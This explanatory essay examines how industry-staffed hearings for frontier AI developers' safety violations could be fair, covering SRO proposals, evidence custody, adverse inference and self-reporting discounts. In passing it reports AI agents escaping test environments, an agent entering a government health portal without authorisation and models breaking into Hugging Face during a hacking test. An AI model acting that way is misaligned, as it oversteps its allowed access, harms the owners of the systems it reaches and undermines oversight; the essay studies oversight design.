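# Fairness of Peer-Staffed Hearings for Alleged Safety Violations by AI Developers

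## What a peer-staffed hearing is and why it is proposed for AI developers

In a peer-staffed hearing, some or all of the people who decide whether the accused broke a rule come from the accused's own industry or profession. Finance, medicine, academic research and sport use versions of it. In 2026, lawyers, AI companies and US officials suggested plans for an industry body that would write safety rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the more detailed plans, the body would also judge whether a developer had broken those rules. No frontier developer appears to have faced such a hearing so far.

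A case typically starts with an allegation from a customer, an employee, a rival or the body's own examiners. Enforcement staff, who will later present the case, then investigate, gathering much of their evidence from the respondent (the company or person accused). The body appoints a panel. At the hearing, both sides present documents and question witnesses. The panel then issues a decision and, if it finds a violation, a penalty. The loser can usually appeal, often first to a higher committee of the same body and then to a government agency or a court.

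The AI proposals mostly place this procedure inside a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). An SRO is a private body, run and funded by an industry, that writes rules for its members and enforces them. A government agency, here called the supervising agency, often approves the rules and can review the SRO's decisions. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which every US brokerage firm must join and which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or permanently bar it from the business.

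### How the idea reached AI in 2026

In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, published on the law and security site Lawfare, Mark Thomas (2026), then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed that Congress create a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for frontier AI. He reasoned that a company that spends longer on safety testing releases later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its next model, so each company has a reason to cut testing short even if all of them would prefer not to. He argued that compulsory membership and binding rules would remove that penalty. He suggested building the SRO on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group that every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI had joined, and creating a new agency to supervise it.

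His example of a violation is a developer whose model scores above a danger threshold on a biological-risk test and who releases it without completing the further tests that the rules require. The body could then suspend the model and impose a fine. This example is convenient because a release is public, so nobody needs the developer's cooperation to prove that it happened. Most of the difficulty in a hearing comes from breaches for which the evidence is inside the company.

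Events in June gave the companies their own reason to want a defined procedure. Days after Anthropic launched its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department placed them under export controls, and Anthropic had to disable both worldwide. According to TechCentral, the department acted because Amazon researchers had found they could get around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious this was and showed that less capable rival models could do the same. It restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules, protocol or playbook. Anthropic had faced a heavy sanction over a disputed accusation, and at no point was there a forum in which anyone could test the facts.

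Google published its own plan, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), on 25 June. The plan links to Thomas's April article and proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, with federal oversight and a board of independent directors and industry representatives. Each developer would publish a safety framework describing which risks it tests for and what it will do when a threshold is reached. Before each major release, the developer would attest that it had followed the framework. Outside auditors would check this once a year. Google's announcement, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), described those audits as voluntary. Google wrote that the FARO should be able to enforce its measures but described no procedure for a developer that disagrees with a finding.

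The best-known proposal has the same gap. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modelled on FINRA, a plan first reported in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Developers would at first share models voluntarily for testing, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, passing them would be required to enter the US market. Hassabis's essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, even gives the body a possible role in coordinating an industry slowdown, but does not say what happens when a developer contests a result. The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the plan within a day, and Musk called it a good starting point. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had instead argued in June for a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models.

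The US government seemed ready to act. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that Hassabis's essay and Bloomberg's report that the White House was reviewing its own plan appeared only three days apart. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of the Bloomberg story, describes an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input.

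At the end of July, Thomas (2026) returned to the subject in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* and called enforcement "the least developed component" of the proposals so far. He wrote that there was rough agreement that models should meet standards before release, but that the proposals left open who checks compliance and what happens when a developer contests or violates a determination. His own answer is the fullest available, at about a paragraph. Enforcement staff would examine developers throughout a model's life. Contested findings would first go to a process aimed at settlement and repair, and only rare, intractable conflicts would go to formal adjudication. An adjudicated decision could be appealed to the SRO's board, then to the supervising agency, then to a federal court. Thomas did not say who would sit on the panel that adjudicates first. The board would have a majority of independent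 members and a large minority from the industry, which is enough to make it peer-staffed.

The preference for settlement is sensible for a body that has to work with the same few companies year after year. But most disputes would then end in an agreement between the developer and the body, and an employee or outsider who made the complaint would not be a party to it unless the rules make them one.

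The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on 15 September it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's tentative name, Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and adds that the companies had first wanted a federally supervised body, but a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a second-hand account in Chinese, attributes the stall to open opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and says the White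 House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

SAFA's planned work includes setting standards for testing before release, writing rules for reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA would run tests itself or who could join, and SAFA's enforcement powers were still undefined. According to this reporting, the companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, which does not support claims that it has already opened.

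On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories promise to run internal controls, have an internal team test them, bring in an external auditor and put a board committee in charge of the results. Trump called the accord morally binding. As National Law Review points out, it contains no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. Duball wrote in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord meant the United States would stick with self-regulation.

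The administration met the signatories again on 3 December, and the companies agreed to a timetable, according to Reuters reporting carried by The Standard and in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and is to announce a process for controls that keep models from reaching technical systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. This review is the closest the Accord comes to a judgment on a breach, and it would be made by directors of the company under review.

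Other governments have chosen differently. Australia announced on 10 November that it would legislate to create a government regulator that could impose "significant penalties" and to require frontier developers to report incidents rapidly, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). In the United States, several bills in Congress would make audits and incident reports compulsory, but none had become law as of late November, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. California already requires large developers to report critical incidents.

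Critics of the industry route make two main complaints. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, told reporters that voluntary compliance makes a standard "only a suggestion". This objection applies to SAFA and the Accord, but much less to Thomas's design, where membership is compulsory and the rules have the force of law. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) goes further, arguing from financial history that even SROs like FINRA can fill only a narrow role beside public oversight. BBB National Programs, which favours industry self-regulation, also supports the distinction between voluntary and binding schemes in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026). A hearing is one mechanism for assessing conduct against commitments, which BBB National Programs says accountability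 requires along with standards, transparency and independent evaluation.

### Why peers, and what is peculiar to AI

Proponents give three reasons for handing the work to the industry. First, much of what a regulator needs to know about training methods and safety tests is proprietary or is practical know-how that only insiders have. Second, an SRO can change a minor rule at once and take comments afterwards, while a legislature may need years. Third, the government cannot match industry pay. In his July article, Thomas puts the going rate for a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year and observes that Congress does not write statutes allowing civil servants to earn that.

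These are good reasons for an industry-funded expert body, but weaker reasons for putting people from rival companies on the panel that decides a case. The argument about speed applies to writing rules, and the one about pay applies to hiring staff. A body that can offer $1 million can hire people who have left the industry. Only the argument about expertise applies directly to the panel, because someone on or near it must be able to tell from a technical record whether a system did what the complaint alleges. Thomas does not think board members need to be eminent researchers, and asks instead for judgment and skill in adversarial oversight. The design could therefore make the expert a judge, a witness or an adviser.

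One difference between frontier AI and the industries where peer-staffed hearings grew up is that the accused AI developer holds nearly all the evidence. A disputed stock trade normally leaves records with the customer, the other side of the trade and the exchange, while a test run inside an AI company may leave a record only on that company's own servers. If an AI agent (a model that takes actions on computer systems by itself) gets into somebody else's network, the network's owner may have logs too, but the facts can still take months to surface. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health statistics portal in June 2026, and the public heard of it from the prime minister in late September. The Australian government later called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

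Google's plan would leave the developer largely in control of the evidence. Auditors would work from predefined sets of documents, the company could respond to findings and plan corrections before the report became final, and the report would go to the FARO confidentially. Google says this is meant to protect trade secrets and sensitive security findings, but such a report would provide little evidence for a contested case.

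The other feature is the number of members. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while Thomas estimated in April that an AI body might have a dozen. He sees this partly as an advantage, since a frontier developer cannot hide among twelve members the way a fraudster can among thousands of brokers. But he also grants that a small membership concentrates power. On a panel drawn from twelve companies, any peer is likely to be either a direct competitor with something to gain from a conviction or a company that expects to face a hearing itself next year and wants a lenient precedent. Antitrust officials also worry about such closeness. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules.

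### What "fair" means here

A usable definition comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had been receiving disability benefits. The government stopped them on the strength of medical reports and his written answers to a questionnaire, and offered him a full oral hearing only afterwards. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to the hearing first. The Court disagreed, and in doing so it set out three factors for deciding how much procedure someone is due:

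- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure produces a wrong result, and how far an additional safeguard would probably lower that risk;
- the government's interest, including the money and effort that the safeguard would cost.

Eldridge lost on all three factors. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so losing them temporarily was less serious than losing welfare payments. The decision to end benefits rested largely on reports by doctors, whom the Court regarded as unbiased, so an oral hearing would have done little to improve accuracy. And hearings for everyone in his position would have been expensive.

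The decision binds government, and how far it binds a private SRO is a separate constitutional question. It is still a useful yardstick because it weighs what each proposed safeguard would improve against the burden it would add. The second factor is especially relevant. The Court found a written procedure sufficient for Eldridge because neutral professionals had written the documents. In a case against an AI developer, the developer writes most of them, so the Court's reason for trusting a decision on documents no longer applies.

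The test guards against wrongful deprivation, a mistake that harms the person who stands to lose something, and it should be widened to cover wrongful acquittals. Its focus makes sense between a citizen and the state, because the state can look after itself, but a peer-staffed hearing affects more people. If the panel wrongly clears a developer, an employee who told the truth may lose a job and a reputation, and the public remains subject to a hazard that the rule was meant to expose. Thomas argues for early regulation because the worst harms from AI could be irreversible and beyond compensation. If he is right, a wrongful acquittal can do more harm than a wrongful conviction. Wrongful acquittals will probably also be more common than wrongful convictions when the respondent controls the evidence and its peers help to decide.

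A little notation makes the wider test explicit. Let *p* be the probability that the developer did break the rule. Let *a* be the chance that the panel convicts a developer that did not, and *b* the chance that it clears one that did. Write *R* for the harm that a wrongful conviction does to the respondent, and *V* for the harm that a wrongful acquittal does to the complainant and the public. The expected harm from error is then

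(1 − *p*) × *a* × *R* + *p* × *b* × *V*

and a safeguard is worth adopting if it lowers this sum by more than the safeguard costs. Read narrowly, *Mathews* looks only at the first term. Nobody can measure these quantities for a real case, but the formula does sort safeguards into two groups. Demanding stronger proof before a conviction lowers *a* and raises *b*, so it helps the respondent at the expense of everyone else, and whether to do it depends on how *R* compares with *V*. Getting hold of complete and authentic records lowers *a* and *b* together. Safeguards of that sort are fair to all sides at once, and the only argument against them is what they cost in money, time and exposed secrets.

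### An invented case

Suppose a safety body requires developers to report any test run in which an AI agent reaches a system outside its test environment. A developer carries out 20,000 test runs and reports none. An employee tells the body that the developer should have reported 40 of them. The developer denies this and offers the panel logs of what the agent did in 500 runs that the developer selected.

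The facts are made up, but the situation resembles current events. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI confirmed that agents had escaped from test environments. Fladgate cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had gone beyond acceptable bounds. SAFA plans to cover incident reporting, which is also part of the Australian plan.

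A record of zero reports has several possible explanations. Managers may have known about the 40 runs and not reported them. The developer's monitoring may have missed them, in which case the developer acted in good faith but has a different and possibly worse problem. The two sides may agree on what the agents did but disagree on whether, for example, a company server that hands out software packages counts as an "outside system". Or the employee may be mistaken, having seen attempts that the test environment blocked. Each explanation calls for a different decision, and the possible outcomes include dismissing the complaint, ordering extra testing and suspending the model. The decision may affect the employee's livelihood and the interests of whoever owns the systems that the agents reached, who may not know that anything happened.

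The developer's offer of 500 logs settles very little. The employee's figure amounts to one disputed run in every 500, so a random draw of 500 logs would contain one on average, and a draw made by the developer might contain none. Letting the enforcement staff choose the 500 would add almost nothing to the cost and would make both kinds of error less likely, since a developer with a clean record benefits from a sample it could not have arranged. Even then, the panel would see only 2.5 per cent of the runs, and the other 19,500 logs would still be on the developer's servers, where the developer can alter or delete them.

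## Getting the evidence from the company that holds it

A panel deciding the invented case would want the run logs, which record what the agent did in each test. It would also want to know whether the developer's monitoring flagged the 40 disputed runs, which version of the model was running, and what managers wrote to each other afterwards. Outsiders hold only some of this evidence.

| Evidence | What it could settle | Who controls it | Who else may hold part of it |
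|---|---|---|---|
| Run logs | Whether the agent reached an outside system | The developer | The cloud provider; the owner of the system reached |
| Evaluation results | What the developer's tests and alarms found | The developer | Outside testers, for the tests they ran |
| Model versions | Whether the behaviour recurs when someone repeats the test | The developer | Usually nobody |
| Internal messages | Who knew, and when | The developer, through staff accounts | Recipients outside the company; owners of private phones |
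| Staff testimony | What the documents leave out | Each employee, whose job depends on the developer | Former employees, who may have signed confidentiality agreements |

The outside copies are useful mainly as a check. A cloud provider might confirm that a machine made a connection on a certain date, but not why the agent made it. To get the rest of the evidence, a safety body can require developers to keep records. It can also copy those records when a complaint arrives, demand documents and testimony, and hold missing evidence against the developer. The record-keeping requirement has to come first, because a log must exist before the body can copy or demand it.

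### Making sure the records exist

US courts expect a party to start preserving evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs lost electronic records, keeps that duty in place and creates no new duty to preserve, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015).

That duty would often start too late to save AI test logs. If a developer routinely deletes logs after 30 days and the employee complains on day 60, the developer has already destroyed the evidence and may have done nothing wrong. Vague complaints the employee made earlier might not have triggered the duty either. *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017), an article in the journal Judicature, cites a decision that required more than "an equivocal statement of discontent". The intrusion into the Australian health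 statistics portal took about three months to become public, far longer than 30 days.

If the body's rules require developers to keep records at all times, nobody has to decide when a developer should have seen the dispute coming. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues for documentation duties on frontier developers and points to aviation, where the software standard DO-178C requires a traceable record throughout a program's life so that regulators can audit it. The paper also argues that such requirements helped aviation innovate by reducing uncertainty about liability. The auditing benefit seems clear, but the effect on innovation is harder to judge, since nobody knows how aviation would have developed without the standard, and flight software changes far more slowly than a frontier model.

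Research on Japan's nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster found that formal compliance hid "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. A poorly drafted record-keeping duty could encourage the same behavior in AI developers. If a developer had to keep records only of incidents that its monitoring flagged, it would have a reason to monitor less. The duty should therefore cover every test run, whether or not anyone thinks something went wrong.

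Health research has a good standard for what counts as an adequate record. In the Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Research Records* (2025), the federal office that oversees misconduct cases in government-funded health research asks for raw data files with their metadata, not screenshots, and says a reviewer should ideally be able to trace a questioned result back to its source. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be:

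- an identifier given to each run before it starts;
- the exact model version and settings;
- every command that the agent issued and every response it received;
- the network connections it made;
- a note of any later deletion and who ordered it.

A summary of the run written by the developer would be like a screenshot of the original record. Assigning the identifier in advance takes almost no effort. If a run disappears, the visible gap helps an outsider check later whether the logs are complete.

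### Taking custody before the respondent can react

Records that exist can still disappear once the company learns of a complaint. Sequestration means taking custody of the originals, or of verified copies, before the respondent can alter them. US universities do this routinely under HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), a rule of the Department of Health and Human Services that appears in the federal regulations as 42 CFR Part 93. The revised version applies to allegations that institutions receive from January 2026. A case begins like this:

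1. An official at the university checks that the allegation describes research misconduct, falls within the rule, and is credible and specific enough to point to possible evidence.
2. If it passes, the official documents that assessment, promptly collects all the records the case needs and opens an inquiry.
3. Whenever possible, the university collects the records before it tells the respondent about the allegation, or at the same moment. It collects more if new items become relevant.
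4. Staff make an inventory and lock the material away. Copies will do if they are "substantially equivalent in evidentiary value" to the source.
5. Where appropriate, the respondent gets copies or supervised access.
6. The university documents who has custody at each stage and keeps everything for seven years after the case ends, including material that nobody relied on.

Universities complained about having to sequester irrelevant records. HHS kept the requirement because its integrity office had found that records an institution initially passed over could prove relevant. HHS estimated that collecting the evidence and opening an inquiry takes 160 staff hours, or roughly $17,700. An AI case would cost more, but a company that trains frontier models could easily afford it. Under *Mathews*, sequestration is a cheap safeguard that greatly improves accuracy. It also protects an innocent company,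 because nobody can later credibly accuse it of editing its logs.

The procedure would need to change for AI. A university can take an accused scientist's hard drive because it owns the laboratory's computers and employs the scientist. An AI developer owns its own computers, so a safety body would need a right of access, in a statute or in its membership terms, that its staff could use on the day a credible complaint arrived. They could copy the data and leave the developer's live systems running, just as a university may copy the data from an instrument that several laboratories share.

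Copying 20,000 logs is easy. Copying the model is riskier, because anyone who stole its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could run it without the developer's safeguards. Instead of a copy of the weights, the body could keep a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the string. The developer's engineers could compute a hash for each log and each stored model version while enforcement staff watched, and the body would keep the list. Anyone could then use the list to detect a later change or deletion. The list would not reveal changes made before that day, so it would still matter that the developer had no advance warning.

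HHS rules also treat an accused scientist's destruction of records as evidence of misconduct if the university shows that the scientist destroyed them intentionally or knowingly after learning of the allegation. Withholding records is evidence if the scientist claims to have them and refuses to hand them over. Either way, the university still has to prove its case, and the destruction or refusal only adds to its evidence.

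Neither provision covers a scientist who deleted all their records a month before the allegation. HHS left institutions free to hold missing records against a respondent in other circumstances but did not specify which. If an AI body copied this wording, its rules would not expressly cover records routinely deleted before an allegation.

### Demanding documents and testimony

Investigators can sequester the records they know about, but they have to ask for internal messages and for what staff remember. FINRA cannot issue subpoenas, as the law firm Gray Reed's *Mr. Worldwide* points out, so it relies on its Rule 8210, which requires members and the people who work for them to answer written questions, hand over documents and testify. Gray Reed adds that the rule covers more than the records brokers must keep by law. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 25-11* reminded members that the rule also applies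 to people outside the United States. Similar reach would be useful against a developer with research offices in several countries.

A case under the rule starts with a letter from FINRA's staff. If a requested document does not exist, FINRA tells the recipient to say so and explain why. In the invented case, the developer would have to say early on whether it has the other 19,500 logs and, if not, when they disappeared and on whose orders. An employee who receives a personal request cannot satisfy it by giving the documents to the firm, so the employer cannot filter them. A recipient who fails to respond, or who does not promptly correct an incomplete or inaccurate answer, can be fined, suspended or expelled from the industry.

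The procedure for objecting to evidence requests should not be copied. A firm that finds a request too broad has to raise this with the staff member who sent it, and can then go to that person's manager, so the people who want the evidence also decide whether they have asked for too much. An AI developer facing a demand for two years of engineering messages could fairly complain about this arrangement. A neutral hearing officer could settle the dispute over scope in a few days.

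All these powers depend on membership. A brokerage complies with FINRA's requests for evidence because it can't stay in business if it leaves FINRA. A developer that didn't want to hand over its messages could resign from SAFA, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. It could then go on releasing models unless the law or major customers required membership.

Compelled testimony is hardest on individual employees. An engineer questioned about an agent that broke into someone's network might reasonably fear a criminal investigation. Although US law gives people, unlike companies, a privilege against self-incrimination, the engineer would probably have no right to stay silent before a private body.

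The leading authority is the Second Circuit's *D.L. Cromwell Investments, Inc. v. NASD Regulation, Inc.* (2002). In 1998 the enforcement division of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, began investigating a brokerage called Cromwell over trading in one company's shares. Federal prosecutors and the FBI soon opened investigations into the same trades and exchanged documents and information with the NASD. After several Cromwell employees contested grand jury subpoenas, the NASD ordered them to give interviews under Rule 8210 and refused to wait until the criminal investigation was over. The employees sued, arguing that the NASD was acting on the prosecutors' behalf.

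They lost. The Fifth Amendment, which contains the privilege, restricts only the government. A private body's conduct counts as the government's if the government coerced or significantly encouraged it, or if the body exercised powers that traditionally belong exclusively to the state. The trial judge had found no direct evidence that the government was behind the interview demands. The NASD had a three-person unit that helped prosecutors, and the court accepted that the unit's conduct in doing so might well count as the government's. But the enforcement division was effectively "walled off" from that unit, and staff from both testified that the demands came from the NASD's own investigation.

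Refusing to testify can end a person's career. Frank Quattrone, who had run the technology group at the bank Credit Suisse First Boston, refused on Fifth Amendment grounds. *Quattrone Sanctioned by NASD* (Henning, 2004) reports that the hearing panel barred him for one year and the NASD's appeal body made the bar permanent.

The limits of the *Cromwell* decision became clearer in 2006, when the SEC sent back the case of Justin Ficken, another broker barred for refusing to testify. According to the law firm Proskauer, the SEC did so because the NASD had denied Ficken the documents he hoped would show that the NASD was working jointly with the government. Katten's *Recent DC Circuit Court of Appeals Case Brings FINRA to the Forefront* warns that FINRA might lose its power to punish people for failing to cooperate if the brokerage Alpine ultimately won its constitutional challenge.

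An AI body would be more exposed to this kind of challenge than the NASD was, because security agencies and prosecutors take an interest in serious AI incidents and would be investigating the same few companies as the body. If an official suggested whom the body should question next, that witness would have a good argument that the government was behind the questioning. Thomas suggests that Congress could give the subjects of an investigation protections like those of the Fifth Amendment. The most useful version would require engineers to answer but stop prosecutors from using the answers against them. The panel would get the facts, and engineers would not have to choose between keeping their jobs and protecting their defence against criminal charges. Only legislation could do this, because a private body cannot bind a prosecutor.

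### When silence counts as evidence

If the developer produces nothing, the panel has to decide whether to draw an adverse inference, which is a conclusion against a party based on its failure to produce evidence it should have. Economists have worked out when such an inference is reasonable.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, studied sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it at no cost, but cannot lie about it. The seller with the best goods offers proof, because buyers would otherwise assume they were average. Buyers then know that the silent sellers' goods are worse, and lower their estimate of them. This gives the second-best seller a reason to offer proof, then the third-best, and so on until only the worst has any reason to stay silent, so buyers can treat silence as a sign of poor quality.

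Ronald Dye, writing about companies and their investors, replied in 1985 that this fails if the evidence may not exist. If some managers have no information to disclose, investors can't tell whether a silent manager has none or is hiding bad news. They therefore lower their valuation of the company less than they would if they knew the bad news, so a manager who has bad news does better by keeping quiet.

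The difference is large, as a worked example shows. Suppose that 30 per cent of accused developers have broken the rule, and that a guilty developer can never produce logs that clear it. Let *q* be the share of innocent developers that can, and assume that all of those do. After silence, the probability of a violation rises from *p* to

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*))

Out of 1,000 accused developers, 300 are guilty and 700 are innocent. If *q* is 90 per cent, 630 innocent developers clear themselves and 70 cannot. The silent group then contains 370 developers, 300 of them guilty, so silence raises the probability of a violation to 0.81. If *q* is 40 per cent, 420 innocent developers cannot clear themselves, so the silent group grows to 720 and the probability is 0.42.

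A panel that convicted every silent developer would convict 70 innocent developers in the first situation and 420 in the second, where the innocent would outnumber the guilty. If the starting probability of a violation is 0.3, silence alone makes a violation more likely than not only if at least about 57 per cent of innocent developers could have produced the logs.

The strength of the original complaint also matters. If only 10 per cent of accused developers are guilty and *q* is 90 per cent, silence raises the probability of guilt to only 53 per cent. A panel should therefore want some independent evidence before it gives much weight to missing logs.

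These numbers are the main argument for imposing record-keeping duties before drawing inferences from a developer's silence. Without a duty, the panel does not know *q*, and a developer with something to hide benefits when the whole industry keeps poor logs. If a duty was in force when the tests ran, nearly every innocent developer should have the logs, so a failure to produce them becomes informative. The inference is also fairer, because the developer knew in advance what it had to keep.

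The duty to keep logs also gives the panel a simpler charge to decide, because it can find that the developer failed to keep them without deciding what they contained. The penalty for failing to keep logs must not be much lower than the penalty for the safety violation, or a guilty developer will prefer not to keep them.

The model leaves out two complications. A guilty developer might forge logs or select harmless ones, so an inference is only as reliable as the custody arrangements and the checks on completeness. An innocent developer might also stay silent to protect trade secrets, though this excuse is much weaker if the panel can order everyone who sees the logs to keep them confidential.

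Federal courts instead consider why a party lost electronic records. Under Rule 37(e), a court can act only if the party should have preserved the information, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harmed the other side, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm. It may presume that the lost information was unfavourable, or decide the case against the party, only if the party acted "with the intent to deprive" its opponent of the information, which requires more than gross negligence.

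*Amended Rule 37(e)* gives examples of how judges apply this. In *Virtual Studios v. Stanton Carpet*, the court refused an adverse inference because the party had been careless at most. In *Barnett v. Deere*, deletion under a routine retention policy did not amount to bad faith. In *GN Netcom v. Plantronics*, a senior executive had deleted a mass of email in bad faith, and the company had to pay a $3 million penalty plus its opponent's legal fees. The remedy was milder in *Cahill v. Dart*, where part of a video was missing and the judge barred a party from offering testimony about what people had seen in it.

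The focus on intent fits the model. Careless people lose evidence that would help them as well as evidence that would hurt them, so a careless loss is only a weak sign of guilt. But someone who deletes files to keep them from an opponent probably knows what is in them.

A private panel would not be bound by Rule 37(e), but it could sensibly borrow the rule's two levels. If the developer in the invented case had lost the 19,500 logs through carelessness, the panel could bar its engineers from testifying that the missing runs were harmless. It would presume a violation only if someone had deleted the logs to defeat the complaint. The rule is weak for AI because it covers only information that a party "should have" preserved, and a developer with no standing duty to preserve logs can often answer that it had no reason to keep them.

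### How a court got at OpenAI's logs

The best-documented dispute over an AI company's records is a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train ChatGPT, and other newspapers and authors brought similar suits. OpenAI held the training data and the records of the model's output.

In the court case, the newspapers' lawyers and experts searched the training data on virtual machines that OpenAI supplied. In a letter to the court of 20 November 2024, the lawyers reported that OpenAI engineers had erased the newspaper team's programs and search results from one of the machines six days earlier. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the folder structure and original file names, and the lawyers said this made it unreliable for tracing where the newspapers' articles had been used. They added that they had no reason to think the erasure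 was deliberate. OpenAI denied that any files had been lost and blamed a configuration change that the newspapers had requested.

Whether or not this was an accident, investigators should not keep the only copy of their work on the respondent's machines. The episode also supports the Office of Research Integrity's guidance, which asks for copies that keep the same file structure and metadata as the originals.

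On 13 May 2025, about seventeen months after the lawsuit began, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to erase. The order could not recover logs that were already gone. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises, and its duty to keep new conversations ended that September. The order was very broad because the judge had no existing rule specifying which logs mattered and for how long. A standing duty that specified this in advance could be much narrower.

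The next dispute was over who selects the evidence. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that OpenAI offered to search a sample of 20 million conversations itself and produce only those that involved the plaintiffs' works. National Law Review (2026) calls these conversations "cherry-picked". Wang refused the offer and, on 7 November 2025, ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample. In December she refused to reconsider.

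According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), her reason was that OpenAI had not shown how the logs put its users' privacy at risk. OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited who could see the remaining material and how they could use it. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs.

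The developer in the hypothetical case makes much the same offer with its 500 logs, but its excuse is weaker because test runs contain few private conversations. It would have to object on grounds of trade secrets or security. A panel could address that objection with the same combination of a full sample, removal of sensitive details and strict limits on access.

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that two months later Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs parts of its president's journal and another 88 million logs. The logs dated from before OpenAI installed a filter that stops ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. The current system could not have supplied that evidence, so a panel also needs old logs and model versions. Wang put off deciding on the plaintiffs' request to punish OpenAI.

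A safety panel would be in a weaker position than this court, which can hold a party in contempt. Even with that power, the court did not settle the dispute over the 20 million logs until more than two years after the lawsuit was filed. A panel that intends to judge a model while people are still using it cannot wait that long, so it would have to agree with its members on access rights and sampling methods before any complaint arrives.

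### Credit for developers that report themselves

Tough rules on evidence could make companies more likely to hide safety problems. In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Buie-Moltz reports in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* that Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, said the worst outcome would be for companies to hide such weaknesses because they expected reporting to bring automatic punishment or a shutdown.

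This is a serious objection, since a body that has to discover every breach on its own will miss most of them. The usual remedy is to reduce the penalty for violators who report themselves. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that a violator will report if the penalty for doing so is slightly below the penalty it would otherwise expect. The expected penalty for a violation then hardly changes, so the deterrent stays almost as strong.

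Suppose the fine for an unreported escape is $50 million and the body has a 20 per cent chance of finding out. Hiding the escape then costs the developer $10 million on average, so the developer will report it only if the fine after a report is below $10 million. If good records and protected informants raise the chance of discovery to 60 per cent, hiding costs $30 million on average, and a fine just under $30 million is low enough to make reporting worthwhile. Strong evidence rules therefore reduce the discount the body must offer for reporting. Real discounts would need to be larger than in these examples, because a report may also bring lawsuits and lost customers, which the body cannot waive.

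Chris Parker, also at the University of Virginia, compares the problem to product recalls. Manufacturers sometimes find defects that customers and regulators cannot see, so they need incentives to disclose them and must face credible consequences if they do not. Cars are an easier case, as Buie-Moltz acknowledges, because an AI system can behave differently with each set of instructions and a company cannot disclose behaviour it never detected. A discount for reporting does not solve this, because a developer that barely monitors its agents has little to report and, without a duty to keep logs, faces little risk of a penalty.

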